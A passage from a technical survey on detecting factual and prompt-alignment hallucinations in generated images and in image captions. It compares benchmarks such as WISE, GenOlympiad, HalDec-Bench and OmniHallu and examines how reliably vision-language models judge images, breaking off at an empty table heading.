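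The photograph raised the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores for the concepts and human ratings from 0.442 to 0.568. TIFA's correlation was 0.354. Huang, He and colleagues also replaced the specific concepts in 100 of the hardest prompts with general ones, such as "dog" for "basset hound dog". Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew the general concepts much more reliably, and its score for the concepts rose from 65.0 to 85.3.

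In *T2I-FactualBench* the prompt names the thing to draw. Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, make the generator work it out. Their 1,000 prompts cover culture, time and space, and natural science, with clues such as "Einstein's favorite musical instrument". GPT-4o receives the prompt with a written explanation of what the image should show, and marks consistency, realism and aesthetic quality from 0 to 2. The final score is

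$$\text{WiScore} = \frac{0.7 \times \text{consistency} + 0.2 \times \text{realism} + 0.1 \times \text{aesthetics}}{2}$$

If a prompt asks for Einstein's favourite instrument, which was the violin, a beautiful, realistic photograph of a piano gets 0 for consistency. Its WiScore is still 0.3, because WiScore also counts realism and aesthetic quality. A hallucination detector should therefore use only the consistency score.

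*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) goes further beyond the literal prompt. Its 800 prompts are divided equally between idioms, designs that combine text and pictures, entities the prompt does not name, and science. An image for "He told a funny joke to break the ice" should not show broken ice, and one for "a trampoline with an iron ball on it" should show the surface sagging deeply. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, writes questions and marking criteria from the intended meaning, and a VLM describes the image before answering the questions. For entities and science, the questions that need reasoning count for 70 per cent of the accuracy score and ordinary details 30 per cent.

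The extra questions helped more with some kinds of knowledge than with others. On science prompts, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.578, compared with 0.494 for VQAScore. On entities it was 0.615, but VQAScore reached 0.613 without any explanation of the prompt. The VLM behind VQAScore may have learned about the entities in training.

### How the newest generators do

The best recent generators score close to the maximum on *WISE*. Most models scored below 0.6 in the original tests, but *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports 0.80 for GPT-Image-1 and 0.89 for Nano Banana, and *ToolArtist* (2026) reports 0.87 for the newer Nano Banana Pro. These generators still often make factual errors when a prompt depends on many facts. *ToolArtist* also tested both on the humanities prompts of WorldGenBench, which scores the share of a checklist that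 an image satisfies, with items such as local clothing, tools and vegetation. Neither scored above 32 out of 100 on any part. These prompts are harder because a village scene in a particular country depends on a dozen facts, rather than the single fact needed for a violin.

Newer tests leave models more room to improve. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) has 801 prompts written to be as hard as possible while keeping the answers checkable. Under strict scoring, an image passes only if it satisfies every hard requirement. The table gives the percentage of images that passed in three relevant categories and overall. GPT-6 Astra is a language model that writes code for a web page, which the browser then renders as the image.

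| Generator | World knowledge | Physical consistency | Counterfactual prompts | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 10.5 | 13.1 | 27.8 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 2.5 | 13.8 | 24.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 23.0 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 13.9 | 8.9 | 13.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra (code) | 27.5 | 25.6 | 38.4 | 40.5 |

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary requests. GPT-Image-2 has a strict score of 74.6 per cent on GenExam, whose tasks come from school and university subjects, according to Hu, Bell and Zheng. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave the same generator 8.80 out of 10 for "real-world fidelity". They gave FLUX 2 Pro 4.66 for alignment with the prompt but only 3.41 for real-world fidelity, so the two abilities do not always go together.

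Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, show that the older scores do badly at this task. They broke each prompt down into small items that the image must get right. For "a convex lens converges parallel light rays", the image must show the rays meeting, not just a lens and some rays. In formal science, CLIPScore's rank correlation with the human pass rate was −0.12 and VQAScore's was 0.04. A VLM given the items and notes on the relevant facts reached 0.88. Even with these notes, it missed 20 per cent of the items that people had marked as wrong, and the miss rate was between 26 and 31 per cent in a rerun with the same VLM and in tests with two others.

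Nano Banana 2 did best of the generators in *KnowVis*. Objects were generally easier for all of them than relations, labels, formulas and arrows. A generator can therefore draw a convincing lens and convincing rays but still get the optics wrong.

### Turning a fact into a requirement

If a prompt states a fact, an image that gets the fact wrong also fails to match the prompt. For example, if the prompt is "a molecule of methane, with four hydrogen atoms around one carbon atom", TIFA or DSG can include a question about the four hydrogen atoms. The benchmarks above work in much the same way, but they give the facts to the judge instead of the generator.

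Giving the generator the facts shows why it failed. Niu and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite their prompts, so that a clue about the flower for Mother's Day became "Carnation". Qwen-Image's score rose from 0.62 to 0.88. But across the models tested, 60 per cent of the difficult prompts remained difficult after rewriting, with rates of 85 per cent for physics and 43 per cent for culture. For most of the difficult physics prompts, then, stating what to draw was not enough. Lim and colleagues found the same with a water molecule, which DALL-E 3 still drew wrong after GPT-4o had lengthened the prompt several times, until it specified an angle of about 104.5 degrees between the hydrogen atoms.

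Newer generators may benefit more from rewritten prompts. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the *GenOlympiad* prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's pass rate rose from 8.1 to 25.0 per cent on physical consistency and from 6.8 to 17.8 per cent on world knowledge.

But if the rewriter adds stirrups to the prompt about Roman cavalry, the stirrups will pass a check against the rewritten prompt. They will also pass if the detector's list of facts contains the same mistake. The benchmarks reduce this risk by having people review their facts, but a detector for arbitrary new prompts has to find the facts on its own.

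### From a picture to a fact

A caption already puts its claim into words, so that search can use the claim as its query. A program can look up "The Eiffel Tower, completed in 1920" and find the date 1889. This is why a web search like UNIHD's suits text. With a generated image, the prompt is usually true and the picture is false, so the detector has no false sentence to search for and has to write one, which takes three decisions.

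A detector that checks an image against the world must first decide what the image depicts. Huang, He and colleagues found that generators sometimes draw a wild boar when the prompt asks for a Baird's tapir. The image may be an accurate picture of a boar, so the detector needs the prompt to know that it should compare the animal with a tapir. Someone who finds the image on a website without its prompt has only the surrounding text to go by. Some subjects also can't be identified by appearance. One of Sun and colleagues' prompts describes the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, Dolly the sheep, but a picture of Dolly looks much like a picture of any other sheep of her breed.

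The second decision is which fact applies. Niu and colleagues give 0 for consistency to an image of a "candle in space" with a normal flame, because a flame needs oxygen. This reasoning is correct for a candle floating outside a spacecraft. Inside one, there is air and a candle can burn, though with a small round flame because hot gas does not rise without gravity. The prompt could refer to either setting. In a diagram, the relevant fact may be a convention. Textbooks show water molecules with a red ball for oxygen and white ones for hydrogen, although real atoms have no such colours.

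Finally, the detector has to decide whether the user wanted realism at all.

### When the user wants something false

Take the prompt "Julius Caesar taking a selfie before crossing the Rubicon". Nobody had a phone in 49 BC, but a detector that flags the phone is useless to this user, and an image without it fails the request. The prompt does not suspend every other fact, though. Caesar should presumably still wear Roman clothes, and stirrups on the horses behind him would still be a mistake. If $K$ is the set of facts that would normally apply and $T$ the set of claims in the prompt, a sensible rule is to check only

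$$K_T = \{k \in K : k \text{ does not conflict with } T\}$$

The rule works well for the phone, but less well when the prompt sets a tone instead of stating a fact. In a cartoon, Caesar might have four fingers on each hand, as many cartoon characters do, but the word "cartoon" doesn't contradict the statement that people have five. Similarly, a painting in a medieval style might well show the Romans dressed as knights.

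*GenOlympiad* includes counterfactual prompts, for which an image that agrees with the world can be wrong. One asks for a football team celebrating because it got the lowest score, so an image of dejected losers would be wrong even though it is more plausible. Nano Banana Pro passed 27.8 per cent of these prompts, more than twice its rate on world knowledge, though the two sets may differ in difficulty for other reasons. A detector that relies heavily on what usually happens in the world could make the same mistake as the generator and accept the image of the dejected team.

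Unusual scenes also cause false alarms. Lim and colleagues criticise WHOOPS, a collection of images meant to defy common sense, for including a picture of a little girl in front of a blackboard covered in formulas. The scene is surprising, but a child can do mathematics, so the picture contradicts no fact.

Most benchmarks avoid these questions through their choice of prompts. I-HallA's prompts, for example, come from textbooks, which readers can expect to be true. The benchmarks still differ in how they treat style. Lim and colleagues instruct GPT-4o not to reject an image just because it looks like a cartoon. Niu and colleagues give full marks for realism only to images that could pass for photographs, so a correct and beautiful watercolour of a carnation could lose up to 0.2 of its WiScore.

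### Impossible bodies and shadows

Some errors are visible without a prompt or reference book, such as a hand with six fingers or a shadow that points towards the lamp. Huang, He and colleagues describe an impossible image in which a generator embedded a keeshond, a kind of dog, in a car window when it should have been sitting inside the car. The image still contains the right dog and car.

Yu and colleagues rate such faults separately from factual errors. In their scheme, distorted structures or objects that pass through each other lower the image quality score, but a wrong fact does not. This separation is useful for a detector because the two kinds of error need different evidence. A viewer has to know what a flag should look like to recognise a wrong one, but can see that the dog is stuck in the glass without any special knowledge.

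*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced RichHF-18K, a dataset that records where generated images have faults. For about 18,000 images, people clicked on the places that looked implausible and, separately, on those that did not match the prompt. They also marked the words in the prompt that the image misrepresented. A model trained on these clicks produces a heat map of likely faults in a new image. This works well for a misshapen hand, which is in one place, but less well for errors in physics, because a shadow that falls the wrong way may look fine on its own and be wrong only in relation to a lamp on the other side of the picture.

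Relations of this sort can be tested with geometry. *GenOlympiad* includes a prompt for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. A program draws a line along the needle and an outline around the sun, and a VLM checks whether both are in the right place. If not, the program redraws them. Ordinary code then tests whether the line meets the outline, so the VLM doesn't have to judge the direction. Shadows from a single lamp would allow a similar test, since lines from the tip of each shadow through the top of its object should all meet at the lamp.

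The method depends on finding the objects first. When the lines still don't fit after several attempts, *GenOlympiad* withholds the score, which is sensible because the detector would otherwise have to guess. But this could also make a generator look better than it is, because the fit can fail when the image contains objects other than those the program was written to find. Each test also needs code written for its prompt, so a program that measures compass needles will miss a six-fingered hand that a person could spot without expecting it.

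More general judges are still unreliable on physics, where Sun and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.578, the lowest of their four categories. Their judge was a 2025 VLM, while the better results in *KnowVis* come from 2026 models given a specific list of things to check.

### Medical and other specialist images

Factual errors can do the most harm in specialist images, and there are few tests for them. The survey by Chen, Min and colleagues found several medical benchmarks for models that describe images but no dedicated hallucination benchmark for models that generate them. Researchers mostly evaluate synthetic scans with general measures such as CLIPScore and FID (Fréchet Inception Distance). FID compares the statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones, so it cannot show that a particular X-ray has an extra rib. CLIPScore can be computed for a single X-ray,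 but it measures only a rough match with the prompt.

The nearest tests concern education. I-HallA has 21 biology prompts. *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026) tests illustrations for the natural sciences. Its results suggest that generators follow instructions better than they fill in what the instructions leave out. GPT Image 2 had the highest mean scores for both following the instructions (0.664 out of 1) and enriching the image through reasoning (0.334).

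A detector for medical images would need more than a list of textbook facts, because real bodies vary. A few people are born with their organs mirrored, with the heart on the right and the liver on the left. A generated X-ray showing this is correct if the prompt specifies that condition and almost certainly an error if the prompt specifies a healthy chest. The detector must also account for the image's orientation, since radiologists normally view a chest X-ray as if facing the patient, with the patient's left on the right of the picture. A detector that ignores this convention could flag correct X-rays as errors and accept mirrored ones.

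## Whether generated images are easier or harder to check than captions

Three studies have run the same detectors on text about images and on generated images. One concluded that generated images are easier to check, but in the other two the detectors mostly scored lower on them. The results depend heavily on which models made the errors, and none of the studies isolates the effect of checking images rather than text.

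### MHaluBench

The first comparison dates from 2024 and used models that are now long out of date. For the image-to-text part of MHaluBench, Chen, Wang and colleagues took photographs from MSCOCO and TextVQA, whose questions are about text in images. Three early VLMs (mPLUG, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4) generated the captions and answers. For the generated images, the researchers took prompts from two benchmarks, had ChatGPT add details to them, and gave the results to DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. Three annotators labelled the claims in both parts and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82.

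The table gives the macro-F1 on individual claims for UNIHD, which gives a VLM extra tools, and for the same VLMs without tools.

| VLM | Method | Text about images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | no tools, no examples | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| GPT-4V | no tools, two examples | 79.1 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4V | UNIHD | 81.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini | no tools, no examples | 62.3 | 53.0 |
| Gemini | no tools, two examples | 74.7 | 71.6 |
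| Gemini | UNIHD | 77.4 | 75.4 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that errors are easier to detect in generated images than in captions. They suggested that this is because people write structured prompts, which lead to fairly uniform images, whereas photographs have cluttered backgrounds and VLMs describe them in more varied language.

This explanation doesn't fit the Gemini results. If the generated images were simpler, Gemini should have found them easier too, but it did worse on them with all three methods because it accepted too many hallucinated claims. With UNIHD, Gemini caught 72 per cent of the hallucinated claims in text about images but only 62 per cent of those about generated images, although its precision was about the same. The prompts weren't written entirely by people either, since ChatGPT had expanded them.

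GPT-4V's better result on generated images could also be due to chance. The published precision and recall are consistent with 1,465 claims for text about images and 395 for generated images. UNIHD with GPT-4V judged 81.9 per cent of the first group correctly and 85.8 per cent of the second. If the claims were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 8 percentage points. Claims about the same image are not independent, so the true interval is probably wider.

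The first column also combines captions with answers to visual questions, so it does not measure captions alone. The later paper *ZINA* (2025), which presents a detector for errors in captions, used only the image-to-text part of the benchmark.

### HalDec-Bench

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directions on a much larger scale. It has about 104,300 labelled sentences, of which 93,180 come from captions by ten VLMs and 11,157 from prompts for generated images. The paper describes 5,500 images from five generators, but the sentence counts imply labels for only about 3,500 of them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the prompts, each three or four sentences long.

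People labelled each sentence as correct, incorrect or unknown. A detector then received the image and one sentence, and scored how well they matched from 0 to 100. The table shows GPT-5's AUROC for eight captioning models and the five generators, with the share of sentences that people labelled incorrect.

| Model | Output | Wrong sentences | GPT-5's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | captions | 26.6% | 85.4 |
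| LLaVA-NeXT | captions | 19.1% | 86.0 |
| Qwen2 | captions | 11.2% | 85.3 |
| CogVLM | captions | 8.5% | 85.5 |
| Llama 4 | captions | 14.8% | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | captions | 8.2% | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | captions | 6.5% | 69.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | captions | 7.6% | 60.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | images | 65.9% | 84.9 |
| GPT-Image-1 | images | 20.3% | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | images | 12.2% | 71.9 |
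| GPT-Image-1.5 | images | 9.4% | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | images | 9.0% | 67.4 |

GPT-5 averaged 77.9 on captions and 73.2 on generated images, but this gap comes from the choice of models rather than from images being harder to check. GPT-5 scored above 85 on four of the eight captioning models, all older ones, and on only one of the five image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Without those five models, the averages are 70.2 for captions and 70.3 for images.

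In the benchmark's most closely matched pair of models, however, images appear easier to check than captions. Google released Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Image in the same month, and people marked similar shares of their sentences as wrong. GPT-5 scored 60.4 on the captions and 67.4 on the images, and six of the seven VLMs that Saito and colleagues tested in both directions did better on the images. The comparison is still imperfect because Gemini wrote the captions, while GPT-4o-mini wrote the image prompts. It also includes only about 190 wrong sentences from captions and 150 from prompts.

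Saito and colleagues also ran UNIHD on captions from GPT-4o and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Its AUROC was 62.6 on the captions and 71.0 on the images, so it again seemed better at checking images. However, for most of the detectors, Stable Diffusion's errors were the easiest of any generator's to detect, and GPT-4o's captions were among the harder ones to check. Llama 4, without any tools, had a higher AUROC than UNIHD on both sets.

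### Subtle errors and uncertain labels

Saito and colleagues found that stronger captioning models make errors that are harder to detect. GPT-5-mini tended to be worse at detecting errors from models with higher scores on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images. Rare errors are not always hard to detect, though. CogVLM and GPT-4o made errors in about the same share of sentences, but CogVLM's were much easier for GPT-5 to detect.

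The labels may account for part of this pattern. In the first version of the benchmark, which Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) called AlignBench, annotators agreed weakly, with a kappa of 0.28 overall and 0.22 on GPT-4o's captions. But kappa tends to be low when nearly all the sentences are correct, and the annotators gave the same label to 86 per cent of GPT-4o's sentences. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves, and when they later rechecked 539 sentences, they found that 97 per cent of the labels were right.

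An error rate of 3 per cent in the labels is a bigger problem for a strong model than for a weak one. Only 7.6 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's caption sentences are labelled incorrect. If 3 per cent of all its caption labels were wrong, and most of those errors were correct sentences labelled incorrect, more than a third of its supposed hallucinations would actually be correct. Even a perfect detector would then have a low AUROC. The same reasoning applies to Gemini 3 Pro Image, so noisy labels could make recent models look harder to check in both captioning and image generation.

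### Locating errors, counts and directions

Finding the wrong words in a sentence is harder than judging the sentence as a whole. In another test, Saito and colleagues told VLMs that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark it. An answer counted as correct if it overlapped enough with the passage that people had marked. The best VLM, the largest version of Llama 4, averaged only 24.2 per cent.

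Errors seem harder to locate when checking generated images than when checking captions. Llama 4 was about equally good at detecting wrong sentences in ShareGPT's captions and in prompts for Stable Diffusion, with AUROCs of 81.1 and 83.0 respectively. But 28.2 per cent of the passages it marked in the captions were marked correctly, compared with 15.4 per cent in the prompts. One possible reason is that the prompt sentences were longer, at about 23 words compared with 18, which left more places for the error to be. Another is that a badly drawn image might contradict a sentence in several ways.

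All the detectors that Saito and colleagues analysed by type of error often gave high scores to sentences that misstated how many objects there were or which way something faced. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to state where objects were in the picture and where any living things were looking, so the prompts asked for details that the detectors were bad at checking. AlignBench notes that the errors of OpenAI's generator often concerned the direction of the eyes. Prompts about colours might well have made generated images look easier to check.

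### Favouring familiar text

VLMs also have trouble with their own captions. Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector on average, with an AUROC of 79.8, but reached only 54.2 on captions it had written itself. Those captions were hard for every detector, so that figure alone proves little. A comparison with GPT-5 is more convincing:

| Detector | On Gemini 3 Pro's captions | On GPT-5's captions |
|---|---|---|
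| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 | 60.4 | 69.8 |

Each model was worse than the other at finding its own errors. GPT-4o also gave higher scores to its own wrong sentences than to Llama 4's. This bias lowers the average for captions because several of the detectors also wrote captions for the benchmark. It may not affect generated images in the same way, because the detectors didn't make them.

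Although detectors received each sentence separately, they were also biased toward sentences from the beginning of a caption, which got higher scores whether or not they were true. Opening sentences tend to be general overviews, and VLMs have probably seen many of these in training.

Saito and colleagues also paired sentences with random images and found that Llama 4 assigned higher probabilities to hallucinated sentences than to correct ones. A captioning model often makes mistakes by writing what usually goes with a scene, and a VLM used as the detector may assign the same words a high probability for the same reason.

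This could be a real difference between the directions. Suppose a captioning model describes a photograph of a man holding a fork in his left hand, but writes "right hand" because that is more common. The false caption is more plausible than a true one would be. If a generator is given the prompt "a man holding a fork in his left hand", it might also put the fork in his right hand, but then the false sentence is the prompt, which describes the less common scene. A detector biased toward plausible sentences would tend to miss the captioning error and catch the generator's. It might also raise more false alarms when the generator draws the unusual scene correctly. Nobody has tested this explanation on generated images, but it would fit the results for the two Gemini 3 models.

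### OmniHallu

The most recent comparison, by Yang and colleagues, also covers video and sound. Half of the 10,000 samples in their benchmark, OmniHallu-Bench, involve images. Four VLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the captions for photographs from three public collections. DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Midjourney v6 generated images from prompts in two existing benchmarks. Three annotators reviewed all the samples, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed.

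In the OmniHallu detector, GPT-4.1 extracts the claims, and GPT-5.2 reaches a verdict using evidence from the object detector and the three VLMs. A smaller trained VLM can settle the clear cases first, so only 34 per cent of samples need the full procedure. This lowers the estimated cost per sample from $0.12 to $0.05.

| Detector | VLM | Captions | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.55 | 69.55 |
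| UNIHD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.26 | 72.45 |
| No tools | GPT-4.1 | 76.91 | 75.16 |
| UNIHD | GPT-4.1 | 78.88 | 78.45 |
| OmniHallu | GPT-4.1 for the verdict | 78.44 | 76.79 |
| OmniHallu | GPT-5.2 for the verdict | 82.95 | 81.81 |

Every detector had a higher macro-F1 on captions than on generated images, by about 3 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 0.4 with UNIHD and GPT-4.1. An older Gemini also did worse on generated images in MHaluBench. The gap seems to depend partly on which VLM does the checking. OmniHallu's lead over UNIHD also came from a stronger VLM, since with GPT-4.1 it did slightly worse than UNIHD on both image-to-text and text-to-image tasks.

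Yang and colleagues suggest that captions are easier to check because a detector can compare a caption's claims directly with the source image, whereas for a generated image it must judge whether the image reflects the prompt. But OmniHallu compares claims from a text with an image in both cases, so this hardly explains the gap.

The types of claim being checked may explain more of the difference. Relation errors were the hardest for OmniHallu to detect. One of the benchmark's two sources of prompts was T2I-CompBench++, which tests how generators combine objects, attributes and relations, whereas the captions describe ordinary photographs. If the prompts led to more relation errors than the captions did, detection scores would be lower for generated images even if each type of error were equally easy to detect in images and captions.

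The published numbers are also too inconsistent for a gap of 1.1 points to mean much. Given OmniHallu's recall on each class, its accuracy on captions implies that about 10 per cent of the claims are wrong, while its precision on hallucinated claims implies about 54 per cent. These rates cannot both be true of the same set of claims. Different methods of averaging the scores may explain the discrepancy.

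### Why the three results differ

The benchmarks differ in several respects that could affect the scores.

| | MHaluBench | HalDec-Bench | OmniHallu-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | existing prompts with details added by ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini | two existing benchmarks |
| Age of captioning models | 2023 | 2023–2025 | 2024–2025 |
| Age of generators | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 | 2023–2024 |
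| Share wrong, text about images | 55% of claims | 15% of sentences | 39%, including video and sound |
| Share wrong, generated images | 49% of claims | 26% of sentences | 48%, including video and sound |
| Disputed cases | majority vote | "unknown" dropped, researchers settled conflicts | dropped |

The age of the models is probably the most important difference in HalDec-Bench. Three of its five generators date from August 2025 or later, compared with two of the eight captioning models in its average. In OmniHallu-Bench, the generators are the older group. Older models tend to make cruder errors, so the generated images there should have been easier to check, but they were slightly harder. Age therefore can't explain all three results.

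**The share of wrong claims** has little effect on the comparison within MHaluBench. If 49 per cent of the claims in text about images had been wrong instead of 55 per cent, and UNIHD with GPT-4V had made each kind of mistake at the same rate, its macro-F1 would have been 81.5 instead of 81.6. AUROC does not depend on this share.

For someone using a detector, however, the share matters a great deal. Take a hypothetical detector that catches 70 per cent of wrong sentences and wrongly flags 20 per cent of correct ones. If $w$ is the share of sentences that are wrong, its precision is

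$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.7\,w}{0.7\,w + 0.2\,(1-w)}$$

If the detector worked equally well on both generators, 87 per cent of its flags would be right for Stable Diffusion 3.5, where $w$ is 0.659, but only 26 per cent would be right for Gemini 3 Pro Image, where $w$ is 0.09. Most flags on the better generator's images would be false alarms.

Dropping disputed cases makes any detector look better, because cases on which people disagree are likely to be hard for a VLM too. Yang and colleagues removed about 24 per cent of their initial samples this way. If people disagreed more often about generated images than about captions, the filter removed more of the hard images and made the gap between images and captions look smaller than it was. In HalDec-Bench, annotators used "unknown" for objects too small to recognise and for things that no image can show, such as a smell. Prompts can also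 include things that no image can show, such as the "fragrant vapor" from a cup of tea in one of GPT-4o-mini's prompts.

None of the three benchmarks scored the added content that *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* addresses, so all three compared hallucinations in captions with unmet requirements in images.

### An experiment that would isolate direction

To isolate direction, an experiment would need the same text and the same kind of image on both sides. One way to get them is a round trip, with people checking each half separately:

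1. A generator draws image $A$. The prompt for this image plays no further part.
2. A captioning model describes $A$ in a text $T$.
3. The same generator uses $T$ as a prompt and draws image $B$.
4. People label every claim in $T$ twice, once against $A$ and once against $B$, without knowing which image came first.

Suppose image $A$ shows two red apples in a white bowl, image $B$ shows three red apples in a blue bowl, and the text $T$ is "three red apples in a white bowl". In the pair $(A, T)$, $T$ is a caption of $A$, and "three" is the captioning model's mistake. In $(B, T)$, $T$ is the prompt used to generate $B$, and "white" is a requirement the image doesn't meet. Both pairs have the same wording, number of claims and picture style.

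A single model could write $T$ and draw both images, so that the text and images wouldn't come from models of different ages and makers. *RealUnify* (2025) tested 12 models that can both interpret and generate images. Such a model may not be equally good at both tasks, so researchers would still have to select equal numbers of wrong and correct claims of each type, such as counts or colours. The detectors should come from other makers because models are biased towards their own text. Researchers should also report the results with and without the disputed claims.

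A detector that receives only an image and a text has no information about which came first. If its scores still differed between the two sets, the errors themselves would have to differ. For example, captioning models might make more plausible mistakes than generators do. To test this, the researchers could show people each wrong pair for a few seconds, record how many notice the error, and compare the detectors on errors that people notice equally often. They could also run every pair twice, describing $T$ once as a caption and once as a prompt. Any change in the verdicts would come from the instructions alone, which matters for detectors such as UNIHD that use different instructions for the two directions.

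Two additions would cover what this design leaves out. Replacing $A$ with a photograph in some trials would show how much the type of image matters. Asking people to list what $B$ contains beyond $T$ would provide labels for added content, though the detectors would need a way to extract claims from the image.

If the detectors had an AUROC of about 75, the experiment would need roughly 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct claims in each direction to measure the difference to within 3 points. It would need more if many of the claims were about the same images. If only 9 per cent of the claims were wrong, as with the sentences for Gemini 3 Pro Image, people would have to label about 11,000 claims in each direction to find 1,000 wrong ones.

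## Whether a vision-language model can judge a generated image reliably

All three comparisons of captions and generated images relied on VLMs to find the errors, as do most other detectors for generated images. TIFA, DSG, VQAScore, I-HallA and UNIHD all show the image to a VLM and ask about its contents. These methods are partly circular because the VLM judge can also hallucinate, in the ways studied in research on captioning and visual question answering.

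POPE and TIFA can both ask a VLM the same question, such as whether there is a chair in the image. Suppose there is no chair and the VLM answers "yes". POPE counts the answer as a hallucination by the VLM, but TIFA counts it as a requirement that the generator met, so it misses the generator's error. A wrong "no" causes a false alarm in TIFA.

A VLM is especially likely to say that a missing object is present when the rest of the scene suggests it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes an experiment by Ye-Bin and colleagues, who removed common objects from their usual scenes and found that VLMs often answered that the objects were still there. A VLM judging a generated image could make the same mistake if the generator drew a dining room but left out the chairs.

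Using a VLM as the judge is only partly circular. The judge answers a specific question, which is easier than deciding what to mention in a caption. It is also usually a different model from the generator, so the two may not fail on the same images. But checking is still hard for VLMs. In *ZINA*'s tests, where the task is to mark the wrong words in a caption, GPT-4o scored 15.8 points lower than a specially trained detector, even though the task includes a human-written description of each image.

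### Answering without looking at the image

Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, tested whether question-based scores depend on the image. They examined TIFA, DSG and a similar method called VPEval, mostly using the VLM BLIP-2 to answer the questions. The questions were designed so that the right answer was usually "yes" or the first option, and VLMs of that period tended to give those answers anyway. On DSG, photographs from MSCOCO scored 79.2 out of 100 when checked against their own captions, while a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100.

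In another test, a language model answered the questions without seeing the images and scored only slightly lower than BLIP-2. Ross and colleagues concluded that the image might hardly be necessary. But BLIP-2's scores fell sharply when they paired each prompt with a random image, so it was clearly using the image.

The two results are compatible. If most images are largely correct, a model that guesses the most likely answers without seeing the images gets a high average score. But it gives the same score to every image generated from a given prompt, so its AUROC on those images is exactly 50. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a method can detect errors.

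Scores also fell as the number of questions rose, with rank correlations stronger than −0.9 on MSCOCO prompts. The correlation was just as strong for real photographs, which contain no generation errors, so at least part of the drop must come from the questions or the VLM.

Newer VLMs are much better but are still biased towards answering "yes". Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, had people and the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B check images for 398 prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. On images from a specially trained version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the VLM accepted 18.8 per cent of those that people judged wrong and rejected 5.0 per cent of those that people judged correct.

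When VLMs judge text about images, they also still give too little weight to the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that VLMs comparing two answers tend to prefer the more informative one, whether or not the image supports it. Its remedy, BIRCH, has the judge write a corrected answer, checking every detail against the image, and then compare both answers with the corrected one. This reduces the bias substantially but does not remove it. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tests for related biases by adding irrelevant material, such as attaching a long description of a man in a café to a question about a singer. Both papers study text about images, so the effect on judgements of generated images could be larger or smaller.

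### Errors on generated images

A VLM trained mainly on photographs might also misread generated images. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* by making generated copies of the photographs in POPE and a similar benchmark, AMBER. GPT-4V described each photograph, GPT-3.5 corrected the description using human annotations, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated several images from it. The researchers discarded images with missing or extra objects and kept those most similar to the photograph.

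All five VLMs were less accurate on the copies. Gao and colleagues concluded that generated images cause more hallucinations, but their figures for the two most accurate VLMs show something else. Half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present, so a model's accuracy $A$ and its share of "yes" answers $Y$, both in per cent, determine how it did on each half:

$$\text{"yes" when present} = A + Y - 50, \qquad \text{"yes" when absent} = Y - A + 50$$

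The table applies this to the adversarial questions.

| VLM | Images | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | photographs | 90.9% | 31.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | generated | 79.3% | 29.9% |
| Qwen-VL | photographs | 75.0% | 9.5% |
| Qwen-VL | generated | 60.4% | 10.5% |

These VLMs invented hardly any more objects in the generated images than in the photographs. Their mistakes were mostly failures to recognise objects that should have been there, which in a detector would cause false alarms rather than missed errors. Some of the "no" answers may have been right, because the answer key came from the photograph and the filter could have missed images in which Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew an object badly or left it out.

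Wang, Bingham and colleagues (2024), in *HaloQuest*, found a small difference in the other direction. They asked VLMs difficult questions about photographs and generated images, and most VLMs did slightly better on the generated ones. GPT-4o, for example, answered 68.8 per cent of questions correctly on generated images and 66.9 per cent on photographs. Across models, the two scores correlated at 0.97. But the two sets of images were not matched, and annotators had kept only coherent pictures without visible faults, whereas a detector must also handle faulty ones.

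Neither study shows that VLMs are generally worse at reading generated images. The VLM's age may matter more, since VQAScore was less accurate in the GenEval 2 study on images from generators newer than its VLM.

### Whether scores fall as errors are added

A judge that gets some answers wrong might still rank images correctly. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) tested this with T2IScoreScore, a set of 165 prompts with 4 to 76 images each. Annotators sorted the images for each prompt by number of errors. For "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", an image without the bear has one error, and an image with neither bear nor lights has two. Some images came from prompts with details deliberately removed, some were photographs, and some contained mistakes that generators made on their own.

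The table shows how well several scores followed the number of errors, as a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

| Score | VLM | All prompts | Generators' own mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
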